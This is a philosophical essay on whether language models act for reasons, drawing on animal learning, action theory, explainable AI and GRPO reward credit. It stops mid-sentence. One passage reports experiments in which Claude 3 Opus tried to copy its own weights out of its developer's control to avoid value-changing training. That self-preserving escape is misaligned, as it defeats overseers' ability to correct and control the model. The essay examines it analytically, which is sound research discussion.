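Adams's rats at first earned food by pressing a lever. In "'Superstition' in the Pigeon" (1948), B. F. Skinner tested what would happen when food came regardless of what an animal did. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a food hopper appeared at regular intervals. Six of the eight birds developed a clear routine. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between deliveries, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner.

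Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. A pigeon happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the next food arrives. He called this a sort of superstition, because the bird behaves as if its turning produced the food. Unlike a habit, which may once have had a point, a superstition in this sense is a response that never had any effect on the reward and persists because reward happened to follow it.

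John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment and published doubts about his explanation in 1971. They recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between food deliveries. The birds did various things early in the interval, but nearly all of them came to peck as the next delivery approached. If chance pairings had created the routines, different birds should have settled on different responses just before the food. Early in training, the birds also often had their heads in the food opening when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking replaced it.

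In 1985, William Timberlake and Gary Lucas likewise argued that the routines come from a pigeon's natural repertoire for finding food, which regular feeding brings out. Their explanation gives chance a much smaller role. It makes Skinner's pigeons weaker evidence for accidental reinforcement than their fame suggests, though it does not rule out that such reinforcement sometimes happens. Odd behaviour that appears under a reward may come from what the animal was already inclined to do.

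### Acting against one's own judgement

People, presumably unlike a pigeon turning in circles, have opinions about whether their behaviour is a good idea, and they sometimes act against those opinions. In a 1970 essay, Davidson defined weakness of will by three conditions: the person does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that, all things considered, the other thing would be better.

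Weakness of will need not involve temptation. Davidson imagines settling into bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, he should stay in bed, since missing one brushing will do little harm and getting up may spoil his sleep. But the feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he gets up. He has a reason to brush his teeth, so he isn't acting for no reason, but he doesn't judge that reason sufficient.

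Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes a driver, Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His overtaking is irrational because he does it for a purpose that he knows it won't serve. If he had wrongly believed that it would impress her, he would have been misguided but not irrational. If his desire had thrown him into such a frenzy that he swerved out blindly, he would have had no purpose at all.

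In compulsion, the person may be unable to stop. Harry Frankfurt's standard example is an addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it, but takes the drug anyway. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that the boundary between weakness of will and compulsion depends on what we can expect of people. A weak-willed person gives in to a desire that a person with ordinary self-control would have resisted, while the addict's desire is too strong for ordinary self-control. Because this standard partly sets the boundary, examining one person's behaviour may not show whether he is weak-willed or compelled.

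Psychiatrists use "compulsivity" to mean repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences, and some have used the devaluation test to look for its cause. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues with patients who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned to give the rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers did, but knew less about which response earned which outcome. When the experimenters told both groups that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the volunteers did.

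Gillan and colleagues took this as a sign of weak goal-directed control and too much reliance on habit. These are separate explanations, and Schulz and Scheuber work out what each predicts for an artificial system. If goal-directed control is weak, the system should have learned little about which response produces which outcome, and devaluing an outcome should not change its responses even after brief training. If habit is too strong, the system should have learned those relations normally, and the problem should appear only after long training. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should then remove the problem, but should not do so if the cause is weak goal-directed control. This last prediction is the most useful for a language model, because the model cannot produce the result just by repeating a familiar account of habits. But the experiment is possible only if researchers can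 find such a pathway and separate it from the rest of the model.

### Reasons the agent is not aware of

Several of these people could not say why they acted as they did, but there may still have been a reason. Butterfill argues that there are two kinds of purposive action. Actions done for reasons happen partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Other actions, which he calls information-based but unreflective, happen because they are in fact reasonable, even if the agent is unaware of the reasons.

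For example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows her purpose, but it takes her a moment to work out why a kiss would console him. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may just run. If he misses it badly, he may be unable to say whether he had hoped to reach the door in time or to make the driver notice him.

Butterfill explains the difference using a philosophical dispute about what makes a consideration someone's reason for acting. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. They may cheer her because she loves lilies, or because any flowers would. Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind makes one of these considerations his reason. Butterfill argues that this state must include seeing how the consideration favours the purchase. Teleologists say that his reason depends on how the action works. On Ruth Millikan's version, Sarah's love of lilies is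 his reason if buying lilies has cheered people in the past because they loved lilies, and those successes explain why he is buying them now. Butterfill thinks that each side is right about one kind of action.

To argue against mentalists, Butterfill cites an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution, and the experimenters then turned it against the solution by making it ill. When it returned to the lever, without having tasted the solution again, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. It stopped only after it received some solution and showed its aversion. Butterfill concludes that the rat pressed to get something it still wanted, because it didn't yet know that it now disliked the solution. If he is right, purposive action doesn't require the ability to think about reasons as reasons, which rats probably lack.

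This seems to reverse the usual reading of devaluation tests, which is that an animal that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Butterfill's argument does rule out an association between pressing and an outcome that is now unpleasant, since that association should have discouraged the rat. But a habit links the lever to the pressing without involving the sugar, so a rat acting from habit would also press vigorously at first.

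A better test is to let the rat taste the solution again after its illness, away from the lever. This should reduce pressing if the rat presses to get sugar, but not if it presses out of habit. Balleine and Dickinson published this comparison in 1991, and the rats that had tasted the solution again pressed less than those that had not. So Butterfill's conclusion about the rat is probably right, although the pressing he describes is not enough to establish it.

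Tom's reckless overtaking is an argument against teleologists. They hold that an agent's reasons are the conditions under which his action normally succeeds, so his reasons always favour the action. Their account therefore doesn't allow for a reason like Tom's, which counts against overtaking in his own judgement. A teleologist might reply that Tom's overtaking is a failure of something that usually works, but this would make Tom merely mistaken or unlucky, when he knows he has a reason not to overtake.

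### Which notions could fit a language model

Literal reflexes need nerves and muscles. "Reflex" can also mean, more loosely, a learned response that associations explain, and a model could have something similar if a phrase in the prompt set off the same output regardless of the rest of the prompt. The idea of sub-intentional movement is harder to apply to models. It would require a difference between what a model notices itself doing and what it does without noticing, and noticing would have to enable the model to stop.

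Arational action and alief both presuppose emotion, or at least something that plays the same role, and that role may not require consciousness. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that valence, the positive or negative quality of a state, need not be a conscious feeling. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether something like valence affects models' choices. They computed a pattern from the difference between a model's internal activity on passages about states such as contentment and its activity on passages about states such as distress. Each model wrote about two zones with meaningless names, then processed the same text again while the researchers added the positive or negative pattern to the parts about one zone. They switched the pattern off before asking the model to choose between the zones.

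In five of the seven models, the choice shifted robustly towards a zone with the positive pattern and away from one with the negative pattern, although the words were identical. But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. The models seem to have registered something good or bad about the place, and Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the models experience anything. A choice between two zones is also unlike kicking a door. Arational action would require the state to produce behaviour that the model did not use as a means to anything else. Alief would require the model to hold a belief consistently while appearances pushed it the other way.

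A habit is a response that persists after its outcome has lost its value, so a system without emotions or a body could have one. A behaviour is superstitious only if it was once followed by a reward it did not cause, so training records would be better evidence of superstition than the behaviour itself. Such accidental reinforcement is possible in model training, but Skinner's critics give a reason to check first whether the model already tended to behave that way.

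A weak-willed model would have to reach an overall judgement and then intentionally act against it. One candidate is "answer thrashing", in which a model works out one answer and keeps writing another, but a fault that breaks the link between reasoning and output could look the same. Compulsion would also require that the model's ordinary means of correcting itself could not stop the behaviour.

Butterfill's notion of unreflective action may be the easiest to apply, because the agent doesn't have to understand its reasons. Suppose a model warns about salmonella only when a recipe contains raw egg, and does so because such warnings earned points in training. On an account like Millikan's, the egg could be its reason for warning even if the model didn't understand why egg matters. The model that adds the warning to every recipe has the same history of reward, but this would not give it the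 same reason. Butterfill's teleologist requires an agent to be somehow sensitive to the conditions that make its action work, and this model would give the warning with or without egg.

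## Whether a language model can act for reasons

Some philosophers think that machines have no reasons of their own, any more than a smoke alarm has a reason to ring. If they are right, raw egg is not a model's reason for warning about salmonella, even when the model gives that warning only in recipes with raw egg. The mayonnaise warning and the hummus warning would then both lack a motivating reason, and the distinction between acting for a reason and merely being caused to act would not apply to models.

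In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) grants that robots' behaviour has explanatory reasons, such as how people programmed them and what was happening around them. He asks whether robots can also act in the light of considerations they take to favour what they do. He thinks the question matters because machines that make important decisions for us should make them for reasons.

Most of the debate concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk", and explainable AI, a family of methods for explaining the outputs of such systems. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that these methods do not reveal a system's reasons, in reply to John Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, who think the methods can.

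### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, you would calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits. From the design stance, you would follow its program. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. You can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect one of the top few. Dennett calls something an intentional system if you can usefully and often predict its behaviour in this third way, and he sees little point in asking whether its beliefs are literal or metaphorical.

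Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* applies the idea to networks that make decisions about people. One example is a network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner, such as his age and earlier arrests, and estimates whether he will reoffend. Its "beliefs" are those facts and the generalisations it learned in training, and its "desire" is to assign a risk score. Suppose it has learned to give a high score to people over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, to people with many offences, and to people who behave badly in prison. Anyone who knows this can predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence rates 7. Real tools can be nearly as simple to predict. Dressel and Farid found that an offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the results of a tool that used 137 variables.

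According to Zerilli, an explanation is often enough for us to judge whether a decision was justified if it describes the system in terms of beliefs and goals, or something close to them, and predicts the system's behaviour much better than chance. Describing beliefs and goals keeps the explanation short. A council that bans tall buildings could publish scans of its members' brains, but residents would learn more from hearing that the members want to protect local recreation areas and believe the ban is necessary. Predicting behaviour tests the explanation, because factors that produced one decision should produce similar decisions in similar cases.

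He also argues from parity that we shouldn't demand a fuller explanation from a machine than from a person who does the same job, unless there is a relevant difference between them. Human brains, like such machines, are too complex for anyone to follow in detail, yet we accept short explanations from judges and parole officers.

Zerilli's clearest case is a network that Ribeiro and colleagues studied in 2016. It distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow and the huskies did not. In Zerilli's terms, the network believed that snow indicates a wolf. That is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, and we can tell this from the explanation alone.

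Zerilli is right that the explanation is enough, but it doesn't need to mention belief, since "snow raises the wolf score" is just as short and predicts the same mistakes. He accepts that explanations without beliefs and desires may work as well if they are brief and accurate. He also denies that machines literally have beliefs, and claims only that something plays a similar role when we interpret them. His argument is therefore about what people need to assess a decision, and doesn't establish that snow was the network's motivating reason.

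An explanation can predict a system's behaviour accurately without identifying the consideration the system acted on. Zerilli discusses a tool that scores offenders using inputs that include age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. He thinks an explanation that cited race would be valuable, though somewhat misleading, because it could predict the scores well even though race was not the input that produced them. Davidson's argument raises the same problem about people, since Amelie's trip to Chicago is consistent with a wish to see either of her friends there.

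Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to explanations that describe only how a decision could have come about. He describes a project in which one network played the video game Frogger and a second explained its moves. The researchers had trained the second network on human players' explanations of their own moves in similar positions, so it produced what a person might have said, whatever had happened inside the first network. Zerilli could reject such explanations only if they failed to predict the next move. For high-stakes decisions, Grimsley's demand to know how the decision actually came about seems the better standard.

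Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues against the argument from parity. People who give reasons for a decision often regulate their later behaviour to fit those reasons. A loan officer who tells one applicant that his income was too low has some incentive to apply the same standard to the next. A program that explains a classifier's decision has no such effect on the classifier.

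This objection has less force against a language model, because the reasons it states remain in the conversation and can influence what it writes next, though they may not do so in the right way. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, on which giving a reason means taking on a commitment that you must repair or withdraw if it conflicts with something else you have said. He applies it to one short answer from Claude about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A longer exchange would be a better test, since the standard concerns what happens once a conflict has been noticed. Even then, a model that kept to its stated reasons in one conversation might state different ones in the next.

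### A dispute with a hiring system

Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who thinks an applicant called April belongs among the top three candidates. His company's software leaves her out. Herbert's grounds are good but not conclusive, so the software may have detected something he missed. It may also be biased against April, who is a Black woman. Without an explanation he can't tell, and either decision will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he is then not directly responsible for the decision, and that the best remedy is for the software to give him its reasons.

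They argue that Herbert needs reasons and not some other kind of explanation. Suppose Yale accepted April after her mother bribed the university. If Herbert learns only that the software would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he knows that the bribe mattered but not how. It may have cancelled the credit April would otherwise get for a Yale degree, or counted against her as a sign of dishonesty, or both. Herbert might agree with one of these judgements and not the other. A list of what counted for and against her, and how heavily, would let him compare the software's assessment with his own.

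This is a good argument that reason explanations would be useful, but the software might still have no reasons. Baum and colleagues try to address this by defining a system's motivating reason functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of it.

If any influence on the output is enough, this definition is too broad. A user's request for a recipe influences a model that warns about egg under every recipe, so even the hummus warning would have a motivating reason. The bribery example suggests a stricter requirement that the information combine with other information as reasons do, so that other reasons can outweigh it and some facts can cancel it.

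A researcher could test for this with four versions of April's application, with and without the Yale degree, and with and without an attempted bribe. If the software treats the bribe as cancelling the degree, the degree should raise her ranking only when there was no bribe. If it treats the bribe as a separate point against her, the bribe should lower her ranking by about the same amount with or without the degree. Herbert could learn something from either result about how the software uses the facts, although a simple formula could produce the same pattern.

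### Responding to reasons

A different argument that models can act for reasons comes from work on moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people control their actions in the way responsibility requires only when the process behind the action responds to reasons. They test this by keeping the process fixed, supposing that the person had a sufficient reason to do something else, and asking what she would do.

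A process is strongly responsive if the person would do otherwise whenever she had sufficient reason to. It is weakly responsive if she would do otherwise in at least one such case. Fischer and Ravizza choose a standard between these two. The person must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but she need not always act on them. They also require that the process be the person's own.

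This approach suits language models because it concerns what would happen in altered circumstances. We usually have to guess this about people, but a researcher can add a reason to a model's prompt, run the same model again and compare the answers.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, claims that current reasoning models are already weakly responsive to reasons. She calls them emergent agents, but reserves free intentional action for future models with more continuity over time and more stable personalities. Her argument relies on functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. On this view, a model trained only to predict text could still have beliefs, because the most efficient way to predict text may be to form internal states that work as beliefs do.

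As *Machine Intentions* summarises it, Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that machines cannot act, because actions require intentions. A functionalist can accept this requirement and reply that a machine has an intention if one of its states does what intentions do. It is not obvious that the machine must also be conscious. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) argues that neither action nor responsiveness to moral reasons requires consciousness.

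Some of Sekatskaya's evidence comes from experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights out of the company's control in 35 to 80 per cent of runs, compared with 0.5 per cent of runs that gave it no information about a new training objective. Its written reasoning in these experiments also included references to the risk that training would change its values.

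So the information made a very large difference to what the model did, but it is harder to say whether the model treated it as a reason. Language models are trained on text that includes many stories about machines that resist being changed, and the information may have prompted the model to continue such a story. Sekatskaya would reply that research on models' internal states supports the comparison with human deliberation, but she grants that nobody yet knows how similar the two are.

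Weak responsiveness is in any case easy to satisfy. Suppose the model that warns about egg under every recipe omits the warning when a user says the recipe must fit on a small card. Lack of space is a sufficient reason to drop a pointless sentence, so the model is weakly responsive to reasons, even though it still adds the warning to recipes without egg, such as hummus. Fischer and Ravizza's own standard would do better here, because it requires an agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and a model that ignored every list of ingredients would not do so. But their account is about control, and an agent can control what she does while acting for a bad reason or for none.

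### Graff's two objections

Graff divides theories of explanation by reasons into two families. He argues that neither allows us to say that explainable AI reveals a system's reasons.

The first family, which includes Davidson's causalism, treats reasons as causes or dispositions of the agent. A black-box model has causes and dispositions, but Graff objects that it is unclear how they could ground the normative attitudes characteristic of motivating reasons. Someone who acts for a reason takes a consideration to count in favour of what she does. When a picture of a husky in snow leads a network to answer "wolf", the snow affects the calculation, but nothing about the calculation seems to amount to taking snow as good evidence.

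One could deny that acting for a reason requires such an attitude. Davidson's paint drinker never judges the paint worth drinking, and on Butterfill's account a rat can press a lever for sugar without any grasp of reasons. Graff can reply that the drinker and the rat both want something, while the network wants nothing. That seems right about the husky network, whose only "desire" is to produce labels. Even Zerilli concedes that the desires of such systems are somewhat trivial.

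One could also say that it is unclear how the firing of nerve cells grounds a person's attitudes. We don't conclude that people have no attitudes, because we have independent evidence of them. Someone who learns that the photographer only worked in winter, for example, will stop treating snow as a sign of wolves. The husky network can't accept this remark as input, so we can't use it to test whether the network treats snow as evidence or merely reacts to it. We could give the remark to a language model that can read pictures and see whether its answer changed. A changed answer wouldn't prove that the model had a normative attitude, but it would be the kind of evidence on which we attribute such attitudes to people.

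In the second family of accounts, to give someone's reason is to interpret her action by showing what was good about it from her point of view. Anscombe's account is one of these. Manson (2004), in *Reason explanation*, likewise treats explanations by reasons as answers to "why" questions that relieve someone's puzzlement about what an agent did. Graff draws two requirements from this view. The explainer must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker, and we must be able to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we recognise.

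Amelie meets both requirements. If someone asks why she wants to see Carol, she can say that they are old friends, and we understand why that would matter to her. The husky network meets neither. If someone asks why it cares about telling wolves from huskies, an explanation program could at most answer that people trained the network to do so, which doesn't present the task as good from any point of view the network might have.

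The first requirement may be too strict. When a dog scratches at the door, its owner can say that it wants to go out, and perhaps that it has heard another dog. There is little more to ask after that, but the explanation still seems to give the dog's reason. Graff could answer that the dog has recognisable concerns, such as company and food, which let us make sense of it after only a question or two. If so, the second requirement matters more than the first.

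A language model can appear to meet both requirements. It can answer any number of questions about why it gave a warning, and it can mention concerns that everyone recognises, such as the reader's health. An objector therefore has to argue that the answers are inaccurate or that the concerns are not really the model's. Models' explanations of themselves are unreliable, but we know this from studying particular models and could not have inferred it from the nature of explanation.

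There is also some evidence against attributing concerns to models too quickly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour. If a person showed the same gap, we would conclude that she didn't care much about the outcomes or didn't believe her work would affect them.

Graff's argument therefore succeeds against the husky network and systems like it. For language models, his first objection is still a fair request for an account of what it would be for a model to take something as a reason, and nobody has given one that most philosophers accept. His second objection becomes an experimental question. He also warns that talk of a system's reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on it too much. This warning applies more strongly to language models, because their explanations read as if written by someone who has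 thought the matter through.

### Neurons that speak for propositions

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look for reasons inside a network, by calculating how strongly each neuron "speaks for" a proposition. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a sample of situations in which to run the network, such as 1,024 labelled pictures.
2. Run the network on each picture and record how active the neuron is. The resulting list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector.
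3. Start with a probability for each picture, say an equal one. Multiply each probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the neuron's activity on that picture, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
4. Compare the odds of a proposition before and after this update. The strength with which the neuron speaks for the proposition is half the natural logarithm of the new odds divided by the old odds.

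For example, suppose that the sample has two pictures of wolves in snow and two of huskies on grass, and that one neuron has an activity of 2 when there is snow and 0 otherwise. Before the update, the probability of a wolf is 0.5, so the odds are 1. The update multiplies the weight of each wolf picture by e², about 7.39, and leaves the weights of the husky pictures unchanged. This raises the odds of a wolf to 7.39 and the probability to about 0.88. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron supports "this is a wolf" with strength 1. It supports "this is a husky" with strength −1, which means that it counts against that claim.

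A neuron that is equally active on every picture supports no proposition, because the update multiplies every probability by the same amount and the rescaling cancels it. This matches the intuition that if the model puts an egg warning under every recipe, the warning tells the reader nothing about whether the dish contains egg. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding their vectors together. One neuron can support several propositions at once, which is an advantage because neurons often help represent more than one concept.

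They first tested the method on LeNet, a network for recognising handwritten digits, which they trained to more than 99 per cent accuracy. Neurons in the early layers counted only weakly for or against the proposition that a picture showed a 3, and those in the later layers counted more strongly. In the output layer, each digit's neuron counted strongly for that digit, and the others counted against it.

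These results could be only correlations, so Hornischer and Leitgeb also intervened on the network. For pictures of a given digit, they found the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its average minus three times its current value, which pushes it in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer.

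In a second, harder test, they took pictures of other digits and tried to make the network name a chosen digit by altering the 20 neurons that most strongly supported it, this time subtracting five times each neuron's current value. This worked about 60 per cent of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. Changing answers to other digits at random would have produced the chosen one only about one time in nine, so the method had found neurons that influence the answer in a fairly specific way.

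But Hornischer and Leitgeb say they are concerned with epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something rather than motivating reasons. A neuron counts as an epistemic reason because its activity would make a proposition more probable to someone who observed it. A tree's rings are evidence of its age in the same way, but they are not the tree's reason for anything.

In the wolf example, suppose the sample for the same snow neuron contains one wolf in snow, one wolf on grass, one husky in snow and one husky on grass. The neuron now speaks for "this is a wolf" with strength 0, since snow no longer goes with wolves. The network has not changed, and it will still call a husky in snow a wolf. The strength has fallen because it measures only how well the neuron's activity indicates wolves in the chosen sample. The interventions are needed to find out what the network does with that activity.

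The method can still provide evidence about motivating reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb apply it to language models, for example by looking for groups of neurons that speak for a prompt's having a positive tone. Suppose that a group of neurons in a language model spoke for "this dish contains raw egg" across a wide sample of recipes, and that silencing them removed the egg warning and little else. We would then know that the model had registered the egg and that this had led to the warning. We would need further evidence to show that the model took the egg to favour the warning, which is the attitude Graff requires.

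### Tracking a consideration

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu suggest doing without motivating reasons. They think a proper explanation of a model's decision would have to supply such reasons, which the usual methods can't do. They conclude that we can trust a model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain them, because justifying a decision requires only normative reasons, which the methods can supply. This is sensible if the justification covers all the cases in which people will use the model. But a model that puts a warning under every recipe gives a justified warning for mayonnaise, and someone who had only tried it on dishes with raw egg would be wrong to trust it with hummus.

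The difference can be described in terms of tracking a consideration, which is a weaker notion than having a motivating reason. A behaviour tracks a consideration if the consideration favours the behaviour, and the behaviour appears when the consideration is present and disappears when it is absent, with everything else kept as similar as possible. Graff can accept this notion because it belongs to the causal explanations he recommends. Tracking doesn't require beliefs, intentions or a point of view, and it doesn't make something an agent. Even a thermostat tracks a consideration, since it turns on the heating when the room is cold.

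Testing for it takes some care in the choice of cases. Below is what three invented models would do with five recipes.

| Recipe | Does raw egg favour a warning? | Model that tracks raw egg | Model that reacts to the word "egg" | Model that always warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with one raw egg | Yes | Warns | Warns | Warns |
| Aioli with "two raw yolks" | Yes | Warns | No warning | Warns |
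| "Egg-free" mayonnaise | No | No warning | Warns | Warns |
| Mayonnaise with pasteurised egg | No | No warning | Warns | Warns |
| Hummus | No | No warning | No warning | Warns |

Comparing ordinary mayonnaise with hummus would identify the model that always warns, but the other two would look the same. The aioli and the egg-free mayonnaise distinguish them. Pasteurised egg is the hardest test, because the egg is still there and only the danger has gone. A model that drops the warning for pasteurised egg is responding to something closer to the reason that justifies the warning, which is the risk of salmonella.

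A warning can also have a backup cause. A model might respond to raw egg and also have a separate habit of warning whenever a user asks for mayonnaise. If a researcher took the egg out of a mayonnaise recipe, the warning would remain, even though the egg alone would have been enough to produce it. The researcher should therefore also test egg in a dish the habit doesn't cover, perhaps home-made ice cream. If the model warns when the ice cream contains raw egg and not when it doesn't, the model does respond to egg, and its warning on egg-free mayonnaise needs a separate explanation.

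## How training rewards behaviour that serves no purpose

The model that warns about egg under every recipe learned this habit because nearly all its training recipes contained raw egg. Useless habits can also form when the training tasks are well chosen and the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, because a reward for a whole answer affects every word in it. Organisms also have many features that do nothing for them. Biologists have long studied this problem, and people who study trained models have borrowed several terms from biology.

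### Functions and free-floating rationales

A heart pumps blood and makes a beating sound, but only pumping is its function. One explanation is that animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the sound made no difference. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander) defends this account, defining a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) extends the idea to learned behaviours, customs and words. Roughly, something has the function of doing a certain job if it is a copy of earlier things that did that job and exists partly because they did it.

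A function in this sense depends on history. A can opener too bent to open cans still has the function of opening them, while a rock on a desk works as a paperweight without having that function. Millikan also accepts that if scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function.

This may not apply to training, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights and does not breed models. The philosopher Garson argues that functions don't require copying. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population. If an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father and then cries that way more often, the cry has acquired a function. Critics object that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting erosion is not the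 function of their hardness. Garson relies on the words "in a population" to exclude such cases. Reinforcement learning seems closer to the infant's learning than to the erosion of rocks, because many training methods compare a model's attempts at a task with one another, so one attempt's success counts against the rest.

The habit of warning under every recipe lasted because it earned points on recipes with raw egg. Its function is arguably to warn about raw egg, which it fails to do under a hummus recipe, just as the bent can opener fails to open cans. One could also say its function is only to earn points, since no grader checked whether any cook fell ill. Neither function is a reason to warn about hummus, so a behaviour can have a function and still be explained only by its causes.

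Dennett's idea of a free-floating rationale is more demanding. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to a chemical that corpses give off. They have no concept of death or hygiene, but there is a good reason for the behaviour, since corpses can spread disease. Dennett calls this reason a free-floating rationale because it explains why selection favoured the behaviour, even though nobody ever had it in mind. He distinguishes the question "how come?", which calls for a history, from "what for?", which calls for a reason of this kind.

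In training, a person often has the reason for a behaviour in mind, as the author of the egg checklist did. But suppose a grader rewards only correct sums, and the model starts checking its working. If the checks catch errors, that is a good reason for them and explains why they became common, even if neither the developer nor the model ever considered it. The goblin metaphors were also rewarded, but nobody has shown that they had a benefit that explains the reward.

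### Spandrels, vestiges and drift

Some traits were never useful. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with the cathedral of St Mark in Venice. Its dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome built on rounded arches has spandrels, and the artists at St Mark's used them for mosaics. Each mosaic shows an evangelist above a man pouring water, and it fits so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the space for it.

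Biologists use "spandrel" for a trait that arises as a by-product of something else. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk because their growth was linked to that of its larger head and hind legs. The animal may well have used its front legs, but that would not explain why they became so small. By-products are likely in a neural network because the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so a change to the weights that improves one behaviour may alter another that is unrelated to the reward.

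A vestige is a trait that has lost its use, such as the wings of a flightless island bird. If the trait does little harm, selection may never remove it. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay on explaining neural networks, suggests that models may have vestiges because they work differently early and late in training. Early on, language models behave much like tables of which words tend to follow which, and they show grammatical patterns only later. Some features from the early stage could remain after the model has stopped relying on them.

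Drift is a random change in how common a trait is. In a small population, a gene variant can spread to every member just because its carriers happened to leave more offspring. Similarly, a habit could spread in training because it happened to occur in attempts that succeeded. How far it can spread depends on how the algorithm distributes the reward for an attempt.

### How a reward reaches each word

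In reinforcement learning, an attempt may get only one score, at the end. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of the attempt contributed to that score.

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. Each rollout is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
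2. The grader gives each rollout a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. For each token in a rollout, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make this token more likely at this point. It multiplies the change by the rollout's advantage, so a negative advantage makes the token less likely.
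5. The algorithm adds up the changes within each rollout, averages them over the group, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

For G rollouts with rewards rᵢ and an average reward r̄, the direction of the update is

(1/G) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of rollout i, given everything before it)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token, and ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to increase the quantity after it fastest. This is called a policy gradient, because "policy" is the technical name for the model's way of choosing tokens.

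The advantage, rᵢ − r̄, is the same for every token in a rollout. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that the decisive step in a solution and the filler around it therefore get identical credit. The advantages in a group add up to zero. If every rollout succeeds, or every rollout fails, each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

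### A tic in one attempt out of eight

Suppose a model begins one answer in eight with the words "Right then", which have no effect on the rest of the answer. We can treat this tic as a yes-or-no choice that depends on one adjustable number, the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are 1 to 7, so the logit is about −1.95.

The update depends on how fast the log probability of what the model did changes as the logit rises. If the tic appeared, the rate is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. If it did not, the rate is −1/8, because a higher logit makes leaving the tic out less likely.

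Now suppose that the model makes eight attempts and four succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. If the tic appears once, in a success, the contributions are:

- the success with the tic: 0.5 × 7/8 = +0.4375
- the three other successes: 3 × 0.5 × (−1/8) = −0.1875
- the four failures: 4 × (−0.5) × (−1/8) = +0.25

These add up to 0.5, and dividing by eight gives an average push of +0.0625 on the logit. If the tic appears in a failure instead, every sign reverses and the push is −0.0625. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than any developer would use, the success would raise the tic's probability from 12.5% to about 13.2%, and the failure would lower it to about 11.8%. GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *DRACO* (2026) describes. The standard deviation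 here is 0.5, so both pushes would double and remain equal and opposite.

Since "Right then" has no bearing on success, it is as likely to land in a success as in a failure when half the attempts succeed, and the expected push is zero. This doesn't depend on half of them succeeding or on the tic appearing exactly once. For groups of eight and a tic with probability 1/8, the expected push is

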